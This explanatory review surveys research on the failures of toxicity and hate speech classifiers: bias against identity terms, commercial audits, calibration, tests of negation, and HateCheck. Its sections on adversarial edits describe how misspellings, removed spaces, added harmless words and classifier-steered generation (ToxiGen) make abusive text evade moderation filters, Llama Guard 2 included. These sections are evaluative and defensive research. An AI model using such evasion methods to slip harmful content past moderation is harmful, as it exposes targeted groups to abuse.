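Blindness eliminates the gap by replacing identity terms with a placeholder, but the placeholder inherited the average toxicity of the terms it replaced, so both sentences get the same high score of 0.61. Logit pairing does much better, giving both sentences low scores. Overall AUC stayed between 0.962 and 0.964 for every method. For terms that weren't on the list, though, logit pairing reduced the gap by only about a sixth.

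Logit pairing also made the classifier miss more abuse. Among test comments with identity terms, it missed 83 toxic comments that the unrepaired classifier had caught, and corrected 20 of the unrepaired classifier's mistakes. One of the researchers judged that in 27 of the 83, whether the comment was toxic depended on which group it named. Restricting the penalty to harmless comments didn't help, because the classifier learned nearly identical internal vectors for all the listed terms and so treated them alike in toxic comments too.

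**Repairs without a list.** Other methods look for suspicious training examples automatically. Zhou and colleagues tried several ways of choosing a third of their training tweets. Keeping the third that a model found hardest to learn reduced the false alarm rate on harmless tweets with identity terms to 6.3%, compared with 9.3% for a random third, and raised accuracy slightly. Keeping the easiest third reduced the rate to 5.9%, but the classifier's F1 on all tweets with identity terms fell from 89.8 to 86.8.

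None of these methods worked on all the shortcuts. The filters that helped with identity terms did little about swearing. The training method that reduced false alarms on swearing raised the rate on identity terms from 10.2% to 14.0%. It trains the classifier alongside a weak model that is given only the suspect words, so the classifier gains little by learning what the weak model already predicts. Zhou and colleagues couldn't use it on identity terms alone, because those terms predicted the labels too poorly for the weak model to be useful.

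They also ran the classifiers on 12,000 tweets by people who had stated their race. The original classifier flagged 12.6% of the tweets by African American authors and 7.2% of those by white authors, a ratio of 1.74. Training on only the hardest third of the examples raised the ratio to 1.84, even though it had reduced false alarms on African American English. Correcting the labels of training tweets in that dialect lowered the ratio to 1.53, the lowest of any method. The 12,000 tweets had no toxicity labels, so the comparison assumes that both groups write toxic tweets equally often.

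### Commercial services in 2024

In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) audited five moderation services, seven years after companies learned of the problem. Between March and August 2024, they sent about five million queries to Perspective and to services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The table gives the percentage of harmless texts that each service flagged in three of the audit's four datasets. HateXplain consists of short posts written by people. ToxiGen contains few slurs and consists mostly of statements about minorities generated by a language model.

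| Service | Civil Comments | HateXplain | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.5% | 44.2% | 7.2% |
| Google Natural Language | 58.4% | 76.8% | 39.1% |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 20.4% | 61.2% | 16.4% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 17.1% | 41.1% | 5.6% |
| Perspective | 3.3% | 42.3% | 1.2% |

Google's service classified 385 of 400 ToxiGen statements about Jewish people as toxic. Half of the 400 were harmless, so it must have flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones. Perspective has the lowest false positive rates on two of the datasets, but Jigsaw, which develops Perspective, published one of them, Civil Comments. On ToxiGen, Perspective's rate is low partly because it flagged very little, missing 75.4% of the hateful statements.

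To separate the effect of the terms from that of the surrounding text, Hartmann and colleagues paired 34 terms for minorities with terms for the corresponding majority and swapped them in Dixon's templates and in HateXplain posts, which gave about 35,000 sentence pairs. Sentences with "gay" scored 0.24 higher on average than the same sentences with the majority term. Most other differences were much smaller, and terms for Latinos usually scored slightly lower than "white". OpenAI's service showed the least bias and Amazon's the most, for Muslim and Jewish terms. Amazon's bias appeared only in harmless sentences, because hateful ones already score near the maximum.

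Google's service flagged harmless texts about Muslims very often, but terms for Muslims had little effect in the swap test. Hartmann and colleagues suggest that related words such as "Islam", which the swaps left in place, may explain the difference. A swap test measures only the effect of the words on its list, so a small effect doesn't show that a classifier is unbiased toward the group.

They also estimated how much each word contributed to the wrong decisions, using SHAP, a method that hides words in many combinations and averages the resulting changes in the score. "Gay", "jews", "chinese" and "homosexuality" were among the words that contributed most to harmless texts scoring above the threshold. Two researchers then read a sample of 928 false positives and sorted them by cause. Neutral sentences in which only the identity term suggested hate made up 27% of the sample for Microsoft,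 20% for Amazon, 18% for Google, 15% for OpenAI and 6% for Perspective. Jigsaw's long work on identity terms may have contributed to Perspective's lower share. Perspective's errors more often involved slurs (23%), for instance in posts that quote or reclaim them. The sorting was partly subjective, and the readers judged 13% of Perspective's supposed false positives to be hateful after all.

### Ranking, calibration and abstention

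Most of these studies test whether a classifier ranks comments fairly or flags them fairly at one threshold. Moderators also use the score as a measure of confidence. For example, they may automatically delete comments that score above 0.99 and send doubtful ones to a person. Surana used DistilBERT and Civil Comments to study how repairs affect this use of the score.

The study compares three training methods. *Ordinary training* minimizes the average error over all comments. *Reweighting* gives more weight to comments from rare combinations of group and label, such as toxic comments about Jewish people. *Group DRO* (distributionally robust optimization) repeatedly increases the weight of whichever combination has the largest error during training.

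Surana then checked calibration. A classifier is well calibrated if about 80% of the comments it scores at 0.8 are toxic, and likewise for other scores. The calibration error is the average difference between the scores and the actual shares of toxic comments.

| | Ordinary | Reweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPSN AUC, gay or lesbian people | 0.801 | 0.917 | 0.896 |
| BNSP AUC, white people | 0.948 | 0.830 | 0.855 |
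| Calibration error, no group mentioned | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.118 |
| Additional calibration error, Black people | 0.085 | 0.230 | 0.027 |
| Harmless comments about gay or lesbian people scored above 0.99 | 0% | 4.3% | 2.1% |

Both repairs improved the BPSN AUC for all eight groups studied. They lowered the BNSP AUC for every group with enough toxic comments to measure it, so toxic comments about these groups more often scored below harmless comments that mention no group. The subgroup AUC barely changed. The repairs shifted the scores of comments about each group relative to other comments, but did little to help the classifier tell toxic from harmless comments within a group.

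Reweighting made calibration much worse for comments about Black and white people. It pushed most harmless comments about a group towards 0, which improves the ranking, but it pushed a few of them almost to 1. "Cops shoot white folks about half as often as black folks", which annotators considered harmless, rose from 0.68 to 0.99. Group DRO removed the measurable differences in calibration between groups, but only by making the scores unreliable for every group.

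Some of these figures are based on few comments. The test set has only 129 comments about gay or lesbian people, so the 4.3% in the table represents at most five comments. Small samples also inflate the calibration error, because chance alone moves the actual share of toxic comments away from the scores. The ordinary classifier's calibration gaps are therefore less certain than the increase from 0.085 to 0.230 under reweighting, where both values come from the same sample.

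The last test was abstention, in which the classifier decides only the cases it is most confident about and leaves the rest to moderators. With ordinary training, leaving the least certain 30% of comments to moderators cut the error rate from 5.35% to 0.75%. With Group DRO, the error rate rose as the classifier left more comments to moderators, because its confidence was no longer closely related to whether it was right.

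Even with ordinary training, abstention helped some groups far more than others. Without abstention, the error rate for comments about Muslims was 9 percentage points higher than for comments that mentioned no group. The difference shrank to less than 1 point when the classifier abstained on 20% of comments. For comments about white people, it fell only from 20 points to about 14. Many of the errors in those comments were confident, such as a score of 0.91 for "His skin is white like the Clintons", so a rule that sends only uncertain cases to a moderator misses them.

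## Misspellings, spacing and added words that lower the score

If a score depends heavily on one word, disguising that word should lower the score even when readers still understand the text. *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments* (Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues, 2017) tested this shortly after Jigsaw launched Perspective, using nine toxic comments that the Perspective website offered as examples. One comment, which tells anyone who thinks differently about climate change that "you're an idiot", scored 84%. Adding one letter to "idiot" cut the score to 20%. After similar small edits, all nine comments scored between 2% and 20%.

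The researchers also inserted "not" without changing the spelling, so that the climate comment told people they were not idiots. It still scored 73%. In log odds, the extra letter lowered the score by about 3.0, more than four times the roughly 0.7 for "not", even though only "not" changed the meaning. These figures are rough because Jigsaw normalizes Perspective's scores.

Nine hand-edited comments can't show how often ordinary typos lower a score. Perspective was somewhat robust to random misspellings of toxic words, so not every typo causes a drop as large as the one to 20%.

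### Why one letter matters so much

Hosseini and colleagues noticed that most misspelled words and random strings got the same toxicity score, 34%. A classifier with a fixed list of words would behave this way, because it replaces every word that isn't on the list with the same "unknown word" token, which has a single learned weight. A misspelled insult, a rare surname and a string of random letters would then all contribute the same amount to the score.

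A tokenizer that splits words into pieces, like DistilBERT's, keeps more of the spelling, but a misspelled word may still lose its effect on the score. "Idiot" may be a single token whose vector became associated with abuse during training. "Idiiot" could be split into "id", "ii" and "ot", whose vectors were learned from all the other words that contain them. A transformer can learn that these pieces form an insult in this order, but only if the misspelling is common enough in its training data.

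Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018), in *All You Need is "Love"*, tested five hate speech classifiers on tweets that were offensive but not hateful. Four labelled most of the tweets as hate, while the fifth correctly labelled 89% as non-hateful. The fifth classifier's success came from its small vocabulary, not from an ability to distinguish offence from hatred. It was trained on only about 2,400 tweets, so on average more than 40% of the words in a test tweet were missing from its vocabulary, and it had learned to associate the unknown-word token with harmless text.

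A low score for a misspelled insult is therefore weak evidence of how the classifier would judge the correctly spelled word in context. It does show that the rest of the comment wasn't enough to keep the score up. But the insult wasn't in a form the classifier could use, so the effect was much the same as blacking out the word.

### Seven classifiers and the same edits

Gröndahl and colleagues rebuilt seven hate speech classifiers from earlier research, two that use short runs of characters as features and five that use words. They then used programs to edit the hateful test texts while keeping them readable. The table gives each classifier's F1 on the hateful class. CNN+GRU and LSTM are types of neural network older than the transformer.

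| Classifier and training data | Features | Unedited | Letters swapped | Spaces removed | Common words added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, Wikipedia | characters | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| Simple neural network, Wikipedia | characters | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Logistic regression, 25,000 tweets with three labels | words | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.48 |
| CNN+GRU, the same tweets with two labels | words | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
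| CNN+GRU, Waseem and Hovy tweets | words | 0.76 | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.64 |
| CNN+GRU, tweets about refugees and Muslims | words | 0.69 | 0.23 | 0.00 | 0.18 |
| LSTM, Waseem and Hovy tweets | words | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.27 |

Removing the spaces turns a whole comment into a single unknown word for a word-based classifier, and all five of these classifiers failed almost completely. The character-based classifiers kept most of their features because the letters inside each word were still next to each other.

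The researchers then removed the spaces and added one word, "love", which was now the only word that a word-based classifier could recognize. F1 was 0.00 for four of the five word-based classifiers and 0.01 for the other. The character-based classifiers scored 0.52 and 0.55, about the same as with only the spaces removed. On Perspective, the same change lowered the scores of the nine comments from the 2017 study from at least 0.88 to at most 0.37.

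### How harmless words dilute a score

The tokenizer can't explain the lower scores in the last column of the table. The program left the hateful text unchanged and added 10 to 50 common English words at the end. Readers would still recognize the abuse, but F1 fell for both character-based and word-based classifiers.

Averaging is the simplest way in which this can happen. Suppose a classifier gives each of the n words in a text a weight and computes

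log odds = b + (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)/n,

where b is a constant. Let b be −2, let an insult have a weight of 20, and let every other word have a weight of 0. A five-word comment with one insult has log odds of −2 + 20/5 = 2, a probability of 0.88. With 15 neutral words added, the log odds are −2 + 20/20 = −1 and the probability is 0.27.

If the classifier added up the weights instead of averaging them, adding neutral words would not change the score. Adding words with negative weights would still lower it, and "love" probably has a negative weight because it is rare in hateful text. A transformer can learn to give the insult more influence than the words around it, which limits the dilution, but added words can still lower the score.

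Gröndahl and colleagues describe the underlying problem as a confusion of *prevalence* with *presence*. A text is hateful if it contains hateful material, however much else it contains, so adding polite words to a hateful text doesn't stop it from being hateful. Ordinary training treats hateful and non-hateful text symmetrically, so good evidence for one class can cancel good evidence for the other.

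Adding harmless words barely affected the logistic regression trained on tweets with three labels, which fell only from 0.50 to 0.48. Most of the non-hateful tweets in its training data were offensive, so everyday words weren't evidence for "offensive", the main alternative to "hateful". How much harmless words lower a score therefore depends partly on which non-hateful texts the developers collected.

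Gröndahl and colleagues suggest going back to methods that look only for hateful keywords, because adding other words to a post would not change the result. But such a method would also flag friendly swearing and posts that quote a slur to object to it.

Adding irrelevant words to an insult reveals more about what a classifier has learned than misspelling the insult does, because the added words lower the score even though the insult itself is unchanged.

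### Repairing the text, the training data or the tokenizer

One remedy is to correct the text before scoring it. In *Shielding Google's language toxicity model against adversarial attacks*, Rodriguez and Rojas-Galeano (2018) generated 1,000 disguised versions of each of 24 toxic comments, at two levels of distortion. At the heavier level, Perspective's average score fell below 0.5 for 22 of the 24 comments. They then added a filter that searched each text for approximate matches to a list of toxic words and corrected them. With the filter, the average score came within 0.03 of the original for 20 of the 24 comments, and the largest shortfall was 0.26. The filter made processing take about twice as long.

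This test favoured the filter, because the researchers had built its word list from the same 24 comments. On a real forum, the filter would miss any insult that wasn't on the list. A general spell-checker doesn't need such a list, but results varied when Gröndahl and colleagues tried one on text with swapped letters. The LSTM's F1 rose from 0.40 to 0.67, close to its original 0.70, but the F1 of one CNN+GRU classifier rose only from 0.23 to 0.43, compared with its original 0.69. Hosseini and colleagues warned that spell-checking could also increase false alarms.

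Another remedy is *adversarial training*, which adds edited copies of the training texts with their original labels. Gröndahl and colleagues found that it worked well against added words, raising the LSTM's F1 from 0.27 to 0.68. It didn't help the word-based classifiers with removed spaces, and none of them scored above 0.02. Each comment without spaces is a new unknown word to these classifiers, so training on others doesn't help. Both character-based classifiers recovered fully from the removal of spaces.

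Misspellings affect character-based features less because a misspelled word still shares most of its letter sequences with the correct one. The byte-level model that Lees and colleagues built for Perspective goes further and has no fixed vocabulary. They tested it on English comments from Civil Comments in which a program had replaced up to 50% of letters with look-alike symbols. On unedited comments, it ranked toxic comments above harmless ones about as well as the three other models tested. All four models did worse once letters were replaced, but the byte-level model did best at every replacement rate.

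Lees and colleagues then trained two of the models further on comments with 30% of the letters replaced. The byte-level model returned to its original level, with an AUC of 0.860. A small version of mT5, a language model with a fixed vocabulary of word pieces, recovered most of its drop in AUC. It reached 0.845, which was 0.021 below its result on unedited comments.

### What a repaired score shows

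Perspective soon got better at scoring misspelled comments. When Gröndahl and colleagues rescored the nine edited comments from 2017, they got scores between 0.38 and 0.94. The climate comment with the extra letter scored 0.94, up from 0.20 and almost the same as the unedited version. Kahu and Ahuja (2025), in *All You Need is "Leet"*, a class project that seems to date from 2019, also found that the 2017 edits scored high by then.

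The byte-level model can't explain this improvement. Jigsaw launched it in December 2021 for ten newly supported languages and kept an older model for the main English score. Jigsaw updated Perspective without publishing version numbers, as Hartmann and colleagues complain, so outsiders can't link the higher scores to a particular change.

Rodriguez and Rojas-Galeano recovered most of the lost toxicity score without changing Perspective's weights, so restoring the score doesn't require a classifier with a better concept of toxicity. Even a classifier that only added up the weights of insults would pass the spelling test if something corrected the spelling first.

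Researchers need correctly spelled tests, such as the negated climate comment, to find out whether Perspective's concept of toxicity has improved. *Not-in-Perspective* (Alexiou and Mertoguno, 2026), whose experiments appear to date from about 2022, reports a score of 0.80 for that comment, compared with 0.73 in 2017. Perspective had learned to handle the misspelled insult, but it still scored "not an idiot" much like "an idiot".

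The byte-level model, which coped best with disguised spelling, still treated some identity terms as signs of toxicity. Lees and colleagues also tested it on template sentences with identity terms in 12 languages. For the Korean and Japanese words for "homosexual", the BPSN AUC was 0.5 or lower, no better than random scores would give.

### Newer moderation models

Disguised text still causes errors in recent systems, though the losses are often smaller than in 2018. *SinoGlyphBench* (2026) reports that 12 language models acting as moderators lost about 5 percentage points of accuracy when texts contained visually altered Chinese characters. *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (Fillies, Robertson and Hancock, 2026) tested the detection of COVID-19 disinformation rather than toxicity. GPT-4o-mini still flagged over 80% of statements with heavily altered spelling but missed most of those in which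 code words replaced the key terms.

Training on disguised text helps more with some disguises than others. In *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity* (2025), a classifier trained on disguised Korean text misjudged 27% of texts with sound-alike spellings, 35% of those with altered spacing or syllables, and 36% of those with inserted symbols. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) found one newer moderation model harder to fool than its predecessor, though several types of edit still succeeded often. It says the improvement may apply mainly to text resembling a known test set.

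### One attention head

A classifier can also fail when every word is correctly spelled. In *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025) used a gradient search to replace words with others that fit the sentence. One of their classifiers correctly labelled "Your observations are consistent with those of most imbeciles" as toxic, but changed the label to non-toxic when "terms" replaced "observations", even though the insult was still there.

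The researchers wanted to know which parts of the network were responsible. Each layer of a transformer contains several *attention heads*, components that pass information between the tokens of a text. The versions of BERT and RoBERTa used here have 144 heads each. The researchers took the edited texts that had fooled a classifier, switched off one head at a time, and counted how many of the texts the classifier now labelled correctly.

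In a RoBERTa classifier trained on Jigsaw's comments, switching off a single attention head raised accuracy on these texts by 70.4 percentage points. In BERT, the largest gain from switching off one head was 50.5 points. Accuracy had started near zero because the researchers selected only edits that had fooled the classifier. The search for such edits had succeeded on 33% of the comments it tried against RoBERTa and 68% against BERT.

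The gain of 70.4 points looks less impressive because about 92% of the comments that the researchers edited were harmless. Even if the search had succeeded on every toxic comment, at least three quarters of RoBERTa's errors would have been false alarms. A classifier that called every comment harmless would correct all of those false alarms.

Switching off the head pushes the classifier in that direction. The same head mattered most for recognizing toxicity in unedited comments, and without it RoBERTa's accuracy on a balanced test set fell from 79.9% to 68.3%. Furniturewala and Zubiaga also switched off the two most vulnerable heads together and varied the share of toxic comments in the test. Accuracy fell by 1.7 points when 10% of the comments were toxic and by 36.9 points when 90% were. They conclude that these heads detect the toxic class. Removing them makes the classifier less sensitive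 to abuse as well as to misleading words.

The results for ToxiGen's machine-generated statements support a cautious reading. About 45% of the texts used against the RoBERTa classifier were toxic, so calling everything harmless would have raised accuracy much less. Switching off the most vulnerable head raised accuracy on the edited texts by only 23.5 points. In Llama Guard 2, a much larger moderation model with 1,024 heads, the same change raised it by 37.3 points, but Furniturewala and Zubiaga did not measure how much the change lowered accuracy on unedited text.

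## Changes of meaning that the score misses

Perspective scored "not an idiot" almost as high as "an idiot", even though "not" reverses the meaning. Sentiment classifiers have made the same kind of mistake, and researchers have tested them for it more systematically.

### Negation, time and names

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a testing method borrowed from software engineering. Testers list the abilities that a task requires, such as handling negation, and write up to three types of test for each. A *minimum functionality test* is a set of simple sentences with known labels. An *invariance test* makes an edit that shouldn't change the prediction, such as replacing one city with another. A *directional expectation test* makes an edit that should move the score in one particular direction, if at all. For example, adding "You are lame." to a tweet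 about an airline shouldn't make the predicted sentiment more positive.

In late 2019 they tested sentiment services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon, along with BERT and RoBERTa classifiers trained on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. The table gives the percentage of cases each one failed.

| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The food is not poor." | 18.8 | 54.2 | 29.4 | 13.2 | 2.6 |
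| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 84.8 | 7.2 |
| "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great." | 98.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 74.0 | 30.2 |
| "I used to hate this airline, although now I like it." | 41.0 | 36.6 | 42.2 | 18.8 | 11.0 |
| One person's name replaces another | 2.4 | 15.1 | 9.1 | 6.6 | 2.4 |
| One place name replaces another | 7.0 | 20.8 | 14.8 | 7.6 | 6.4 |

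Random guessing would get some of these sentences right, so failing all of them suggests that the service consistently relied on "awful" or "great" regardless of the negation. The failures on names are rarer but harder to excuse, because a name gives no information about the flight. Ribeiro and colleagues counted these failures only if the predicted label changed and the probability moved by more than 0.1.

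BERT correctly classified 91.5% of the Treebank's own sentences with negation, so the standard test hadn't revealed these failures. Ordinary sentences probably contain other clues to their sentiment, which the templates remove. For the same reason, the failure rates don't estimate how often these services misjudged real tweets. Microsoft's sentiment team already had its own tests for negation, but in a session of about five hours with CheckList, it found many bugs it hadn't known about.

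### Reviews rewritten to reverse the verdict

For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid crowd workers to edit real IMDb reviews until the opposite label fitted, keeping each review coherent and making no unnecessary changes. One worker changed a sports film's "worst" scene to its "wildest" and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8. Another put "deep" and "realistic" in quotation marks to make the praise sarcastic.

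They trained several classifiers on 1,707 original reviews, then on these reviews plus their revised versions, and tested the classifiers on 488 other pairs of original and revised reviews. The support vector machine (SVM) and naive Bayes classifiers use only word frequencies. The figures show the percentage of reviews each classifier labeled correctly.

| Classifier | Trained on originals: original reviews | Trained on originals: revised reviews | Trained on both: original reviews | Trained on both: revised reviews |
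|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 80.0 | 51.0 | 83.7 | 87.3 |
| Naive Bayes | 74.9 | 47.3 | 86.1 | 91.2 |
| LSTM | 79.3 | 55.7 | 81.5 | 92.0 |
| BERT | 87.4 | 82.2 | 88.5 | 95.1 |

The two word-frequency classifiers performed at about chance level on the revised reviews. Training on more original reviews hardly helped. With 19,000 of them, the SVM was still only 60.9% accurate on the revised reviews.

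The revised reviews help because every word the editor didn't change now occurs equally often under both labels. The original classifiers had learned to associate "romantic" with praise and "horror" with complaints. In the combined data, these words don't predict the label, so training gives them little weight.

Part of the improvement may come from classifiers learning the editors' habits. An SVM trained only on revised reviews classified 91.2% of revised reviews correctly but only 58.3% of originals, which suggests that the revisions also contain shortcuts. Results on other websites are better evidence that adding revisions to the training data helps. Training on a mix of originals and revisions, rather than the same number of originals alone, raised accuracy on Amazon reviews from 66.9% to 82.6% for naive Bayes and from 80.0% to 85.1% for BERT.

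Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* that the researchers who build a dataset should make such edits themselves. A *contrast set* is a group of small variations on one test example, most of which have a different correct label from the original. BERT's accuracy fell from 93.8% on original IMDb reviews to 84.2% on 488 edited ones. People scored 94.3% on a sample of the originals and 93.9% on a sample of the edited reviews, so the edited reviews weren't simply harder to read.

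Gardner and colleagues also measured *consistency*, the share of sets in which a model labels both the original and every edited version correctly. Because the edits reverse a review's sentiment, a classifier that gave both versions the same label would get exactly one review in each pair right, for a consistency of 0. BERT reached 77.8%, which means its label changed correctly in most pairs. This is close to the 79% expected if its errors on the two versions were unrelated (0.938 × 0.842).

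Neither method can show that a classifier has learned the task. Gardner and colleagues point out that a contrast set can reveal a wrong decision near one example, but that nobody can write out every variation a model would need to classify correctly.

### Deleting most of the words

Deleting words is another way to test for this insensitivity, because a classifier should become less confident when most of a text is gone. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) measured each word's importance by occlusion, which means removing the word from the text x and recording the drop in f(y | x), the model's probability for its predicted label y. Their method, *input reduction*, repeatedly deletes the least important word and recalculates importance for as long as the prediction stays the same. The remaining words should be the ones that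 justify the prediction.

Input reduction can remove the words people need to understand a question without changing the model's answer. One model correctly answered "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" from a passage about Nikola Tesla. When input reduction cut the question to the single word "did", the model gave the same answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. Questions from the same dataset shrank to 2.3 words on average. People scored an F1 of 32 on the shortened questions, compared with 81 on the full ones.

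Feng and colleagues report similar results for sentiment in IMDb reviews, but give detailed figures only for other tasks. Sentiment is a less clear case, because a model has some reason to stay confident when the only word left is "superb". Staying confident points to a flaw in the model when the remaining word expresses no opinion.

Ordinary training rewards confidence in the correct label and never shows the model a fragment that deserves no label. Feng and colleagues therefore trained their models further to maximize

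Σ log f(y | x) + λ · Σ H(f(y | x̃)),

where x̃ is a reduced text and H is entropy, which is highest when the model considers all labels equally likely. The average reduced question grew from 2.3 to 5.0 words with no loss of accuracy. Training on randomly shortened texts brought no such improvement.

### HateCheck

*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) is the most thorough test of this kind for hate speech. It is based on earlier research and interviews with 21 employees of organizations that deal with online hate. Several interviewees complained that moderation systems flag people who quote a hateful post to object to it.

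HateCheck contains 3,728 short texts in 29 functional tests for hate speech, defined as abuse aimed at a protected group or at people for belonging to one. Eighteen tests contain hateful texts, including insults, threats, slurs, hate phrased as a question or an opinion, and disguised spellings. The other eleven contain harmless texts that resemble hateful ones, such as "I love immigrants", which differs from "I hate immigrants" by one word. Five annotators judged every text, and Röttger and colleagues kept only those that at least four labeled as intended.

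They tested two BERT classifiers, trained on about 25,000 and 100,000 tweets, and two commercial services, Perspective and SiftNinja. They used Perspective's score for attacks on identity, with a threshold of 0.5. The table gives the percentage of texts that each classified correctly.

| Test | BERT, 25,000 tweets | BERT, 100,000 tweets | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All hateful texts | 75.5 | 65.5 | 89.5 | 9.0 |
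| All harmless texts | 36.0 | 48.5 | 48.2 | 86.6 |
| Hate expressed by negating something positive | 85.0 | 60.7 | 96.4 | 2.9 |
| Negated hate ("No Muslim deserves to die") | 12.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 | 96.2 |
| Counterspeech that quotes hate | 26.6 | 32.9 | 15.6 | 79.8 |
| Counterspeech that refers to hate | 29.1 | 29.8 | 18.4 | 79.4 |
| Neutral mentions of a group | 20.6 | 58.7 | 84.1 | 100.0 |
| Positive mentions of a group | 21.7 | 52.9 | 54.0 | 100.0 |
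| Reclaimed slurs | 39.5 | 33.3 | 28.4 | 18.5 |
| Harmless swearing | 99.0 | 100.0 | 98.0 | 100.0 |

Perspective's 96.4% on hate expressed through negation is weak evidence that it handles negation well. As the next row shows, it flagged nearly every text that combined a group with negative or violent words, whether the negation made the text hateful or harmless. SiftNinja made the opposite error by labeling almost every text harmless, so its high scores on negated hate and neutral mentions are little evidence that it can distinguish them from hate.

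Misclassifying counterspeech is the most harmful failure for a forum, because it penalizes people for opposing abuse. Perspective's good results on swearing come from its identity-attack score, not its toxicity score, so they are consistent with its record of overrating profanity.

### Hostility without abusive words

A classifier that relies on abusive words should also miss hostility that contains none. In HateCheck, Perspective correctly classified 85.0% of implied insults, such as saying that a group belongs in a zoo, compared with at least 95.7% of open insults. Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) generated such implied statements on a large scale for *ToxiGen*. They gave GPT-3 lists of example sentences about one of 13 minority groups, either harmless or subtly hostile, and had it continue the lists. Of the resulting 274,186 statements, 98.2% contain no swear words or slurs. One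 says that a group's members have been bred for sports and entertainment and are good for little else.

For about 14,000 of the statements, Hartvigsen and colleagues used a classifier to steer GPT-3. At each step, their program preferred words with a high value of

0.5 · log p(word | text so far) + 0.5 · log p(desired label | text with the word).

The first term keeps the text fluent. When the prompt was hostile, the program aimed for the label "harmless", so it searched for hostile text that the classifier would pass. In a comparison on 125 prompts, steering raised the share of statements that the classifier mislabeled from 16.8% to 26.4%. It also made many statements less hostile. Human raters found 40.3% of those from hostile prompts toxic, compared with 67.7% without steering.

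HateBERT and the RoBERTa model from Zhou and colleagues each had an AUC of 0.57, barely above chance, on the part of ToxiGen that people had checked. After further training on ToxiGen, they reached 0.96 and 0.93. The gains were much smaller on three collections of human-written text. For example, HateBERT rose from 0.60 to 0.67 on tweets with implied hate. Most of what it had learned seems to have been specific to ToxiGen's GPT-3-generated statements.

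The labels are also unreliable, because Hartvigsen and colleagues labelled most statements based on the prompt used to generate them rather than on what the statements said. Atil and colleagues found these labels particularly noisy and had people relabel some of the statements.

### Large language models in 2025 and 2026

The figures above are for models from 2022 or earlier. Large language models, which classify text when given an instruction, have since gradually removed much of the problem. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) ran HateCheck on three openly downloadable models, Llama-3, Mistral and Flan-T5. Llama-3 wrongly flagged 8% of neutral mentions and 37% of negated hate, far less than Perspective did in 2020. But it also flagged 94% of the counterspeech that quoted hate, and the other two models flagged 77% and 85%.

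The strongest models of 2026 do much better. *To Jev or Not?* (Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos, 2026) reports HateCheck results as macro-F1, the average of F1 on hateful and on harmless texts. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol scored 0.976 and GPT-5.6 Luna 0.974. The paper doesn't break these scores down by functional test, but the overall score limits how badly a model can have done on any one test. With a score of 0.976, GPT-6 Sol can have wrongly flagged at most about 80 of the 1,165 harmless texts. Even if all 80 were among the 314 counterspeech texts, it would have got about 75% of those right, compared with 17% for Perspective.

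GPT-6 Sol's instructions helped somewhat, because they included HateCheck's definition of hate speech, under which counterspeech, negated hate and reclaimed slurs are not hateful. HateCheck has also been public for years, so newer models may have been trained on its texts. Small models do poorly even with the definition. Qwen3.5-2B, which has two billion parameters, scored 0.483.

*Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) tested four other current models, including DeepSeek Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash, without giving them HateCheck's definition in the main test. Their balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on hateful and on harmless texts, was between 0.953 and 0.966, compared with 0.69 for Perspective in 2020. On the film reviews from Kaushik and colleagues, originals and revisions together, the four models scored between 0.917 and 0.948 without specific training on these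 pairs. A model that ignored the edits would score about 0.5, so good models can now usually detect when a few changed words reverse a review's verdict.

**Who the target is.** The four models still over-flagged reclaimed slurs on HateCheck. Two of them, Hy4 Preview and DeepSeek Flash, also missed hate against women more often than the same sentences about other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points respectively. The gap was much larger in 2020, when the BERT classifier trained on 25,000 tweets was right on 35% of texts about women and about 70% of those about other groups.

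Wang and Song compared the reasons the models gave. When Hy4 Preview missed a hateful sentence about women, it typically described the sentence as personal dislike, but it described the same sentence about another group as an attack on that group. Adding a definition that lists sex as a protected characteristic didn't eliminate the difference. A model's stated reasons may not be what produced its answer, but the matching sentences received different labels regardless.

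Progress in detecting implied hostility is less clear. *SEAHateCheck* (2026) extends HateCheck to Southeast Asian languages. In one of these languages, OpenAI's o3 recognized 97% of direct threats and 88% of implied insults, while a DeepSeek model recognized 71% and 38%. Atil and colleagues tested models from 2024 and early 2025 on 982 relabelled texts, some of them from ToxiGen. The reasoning model o4-mini classified 78% correctly, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 77% and Perspective 50%. Asking Claude to reason step by step lowered its accuracy to 73%. The annotators agreed only moderately (an alpha of 0.56), so no model could be expected to score near 100%.

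Many implied insults depend on the surrounding conversation, which HateCheck and ToxiGen leave out. In *ToxiREX*, Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026) had native speakers annotate nearly 3,000 Reddit comments in six languages within their threads, recording what each comment implied and about whom. A comment can sound like praise and still be hostile, such as the claim that white people invented civilization. Language models identified such implications better than chance but left a lot of room for improvement.

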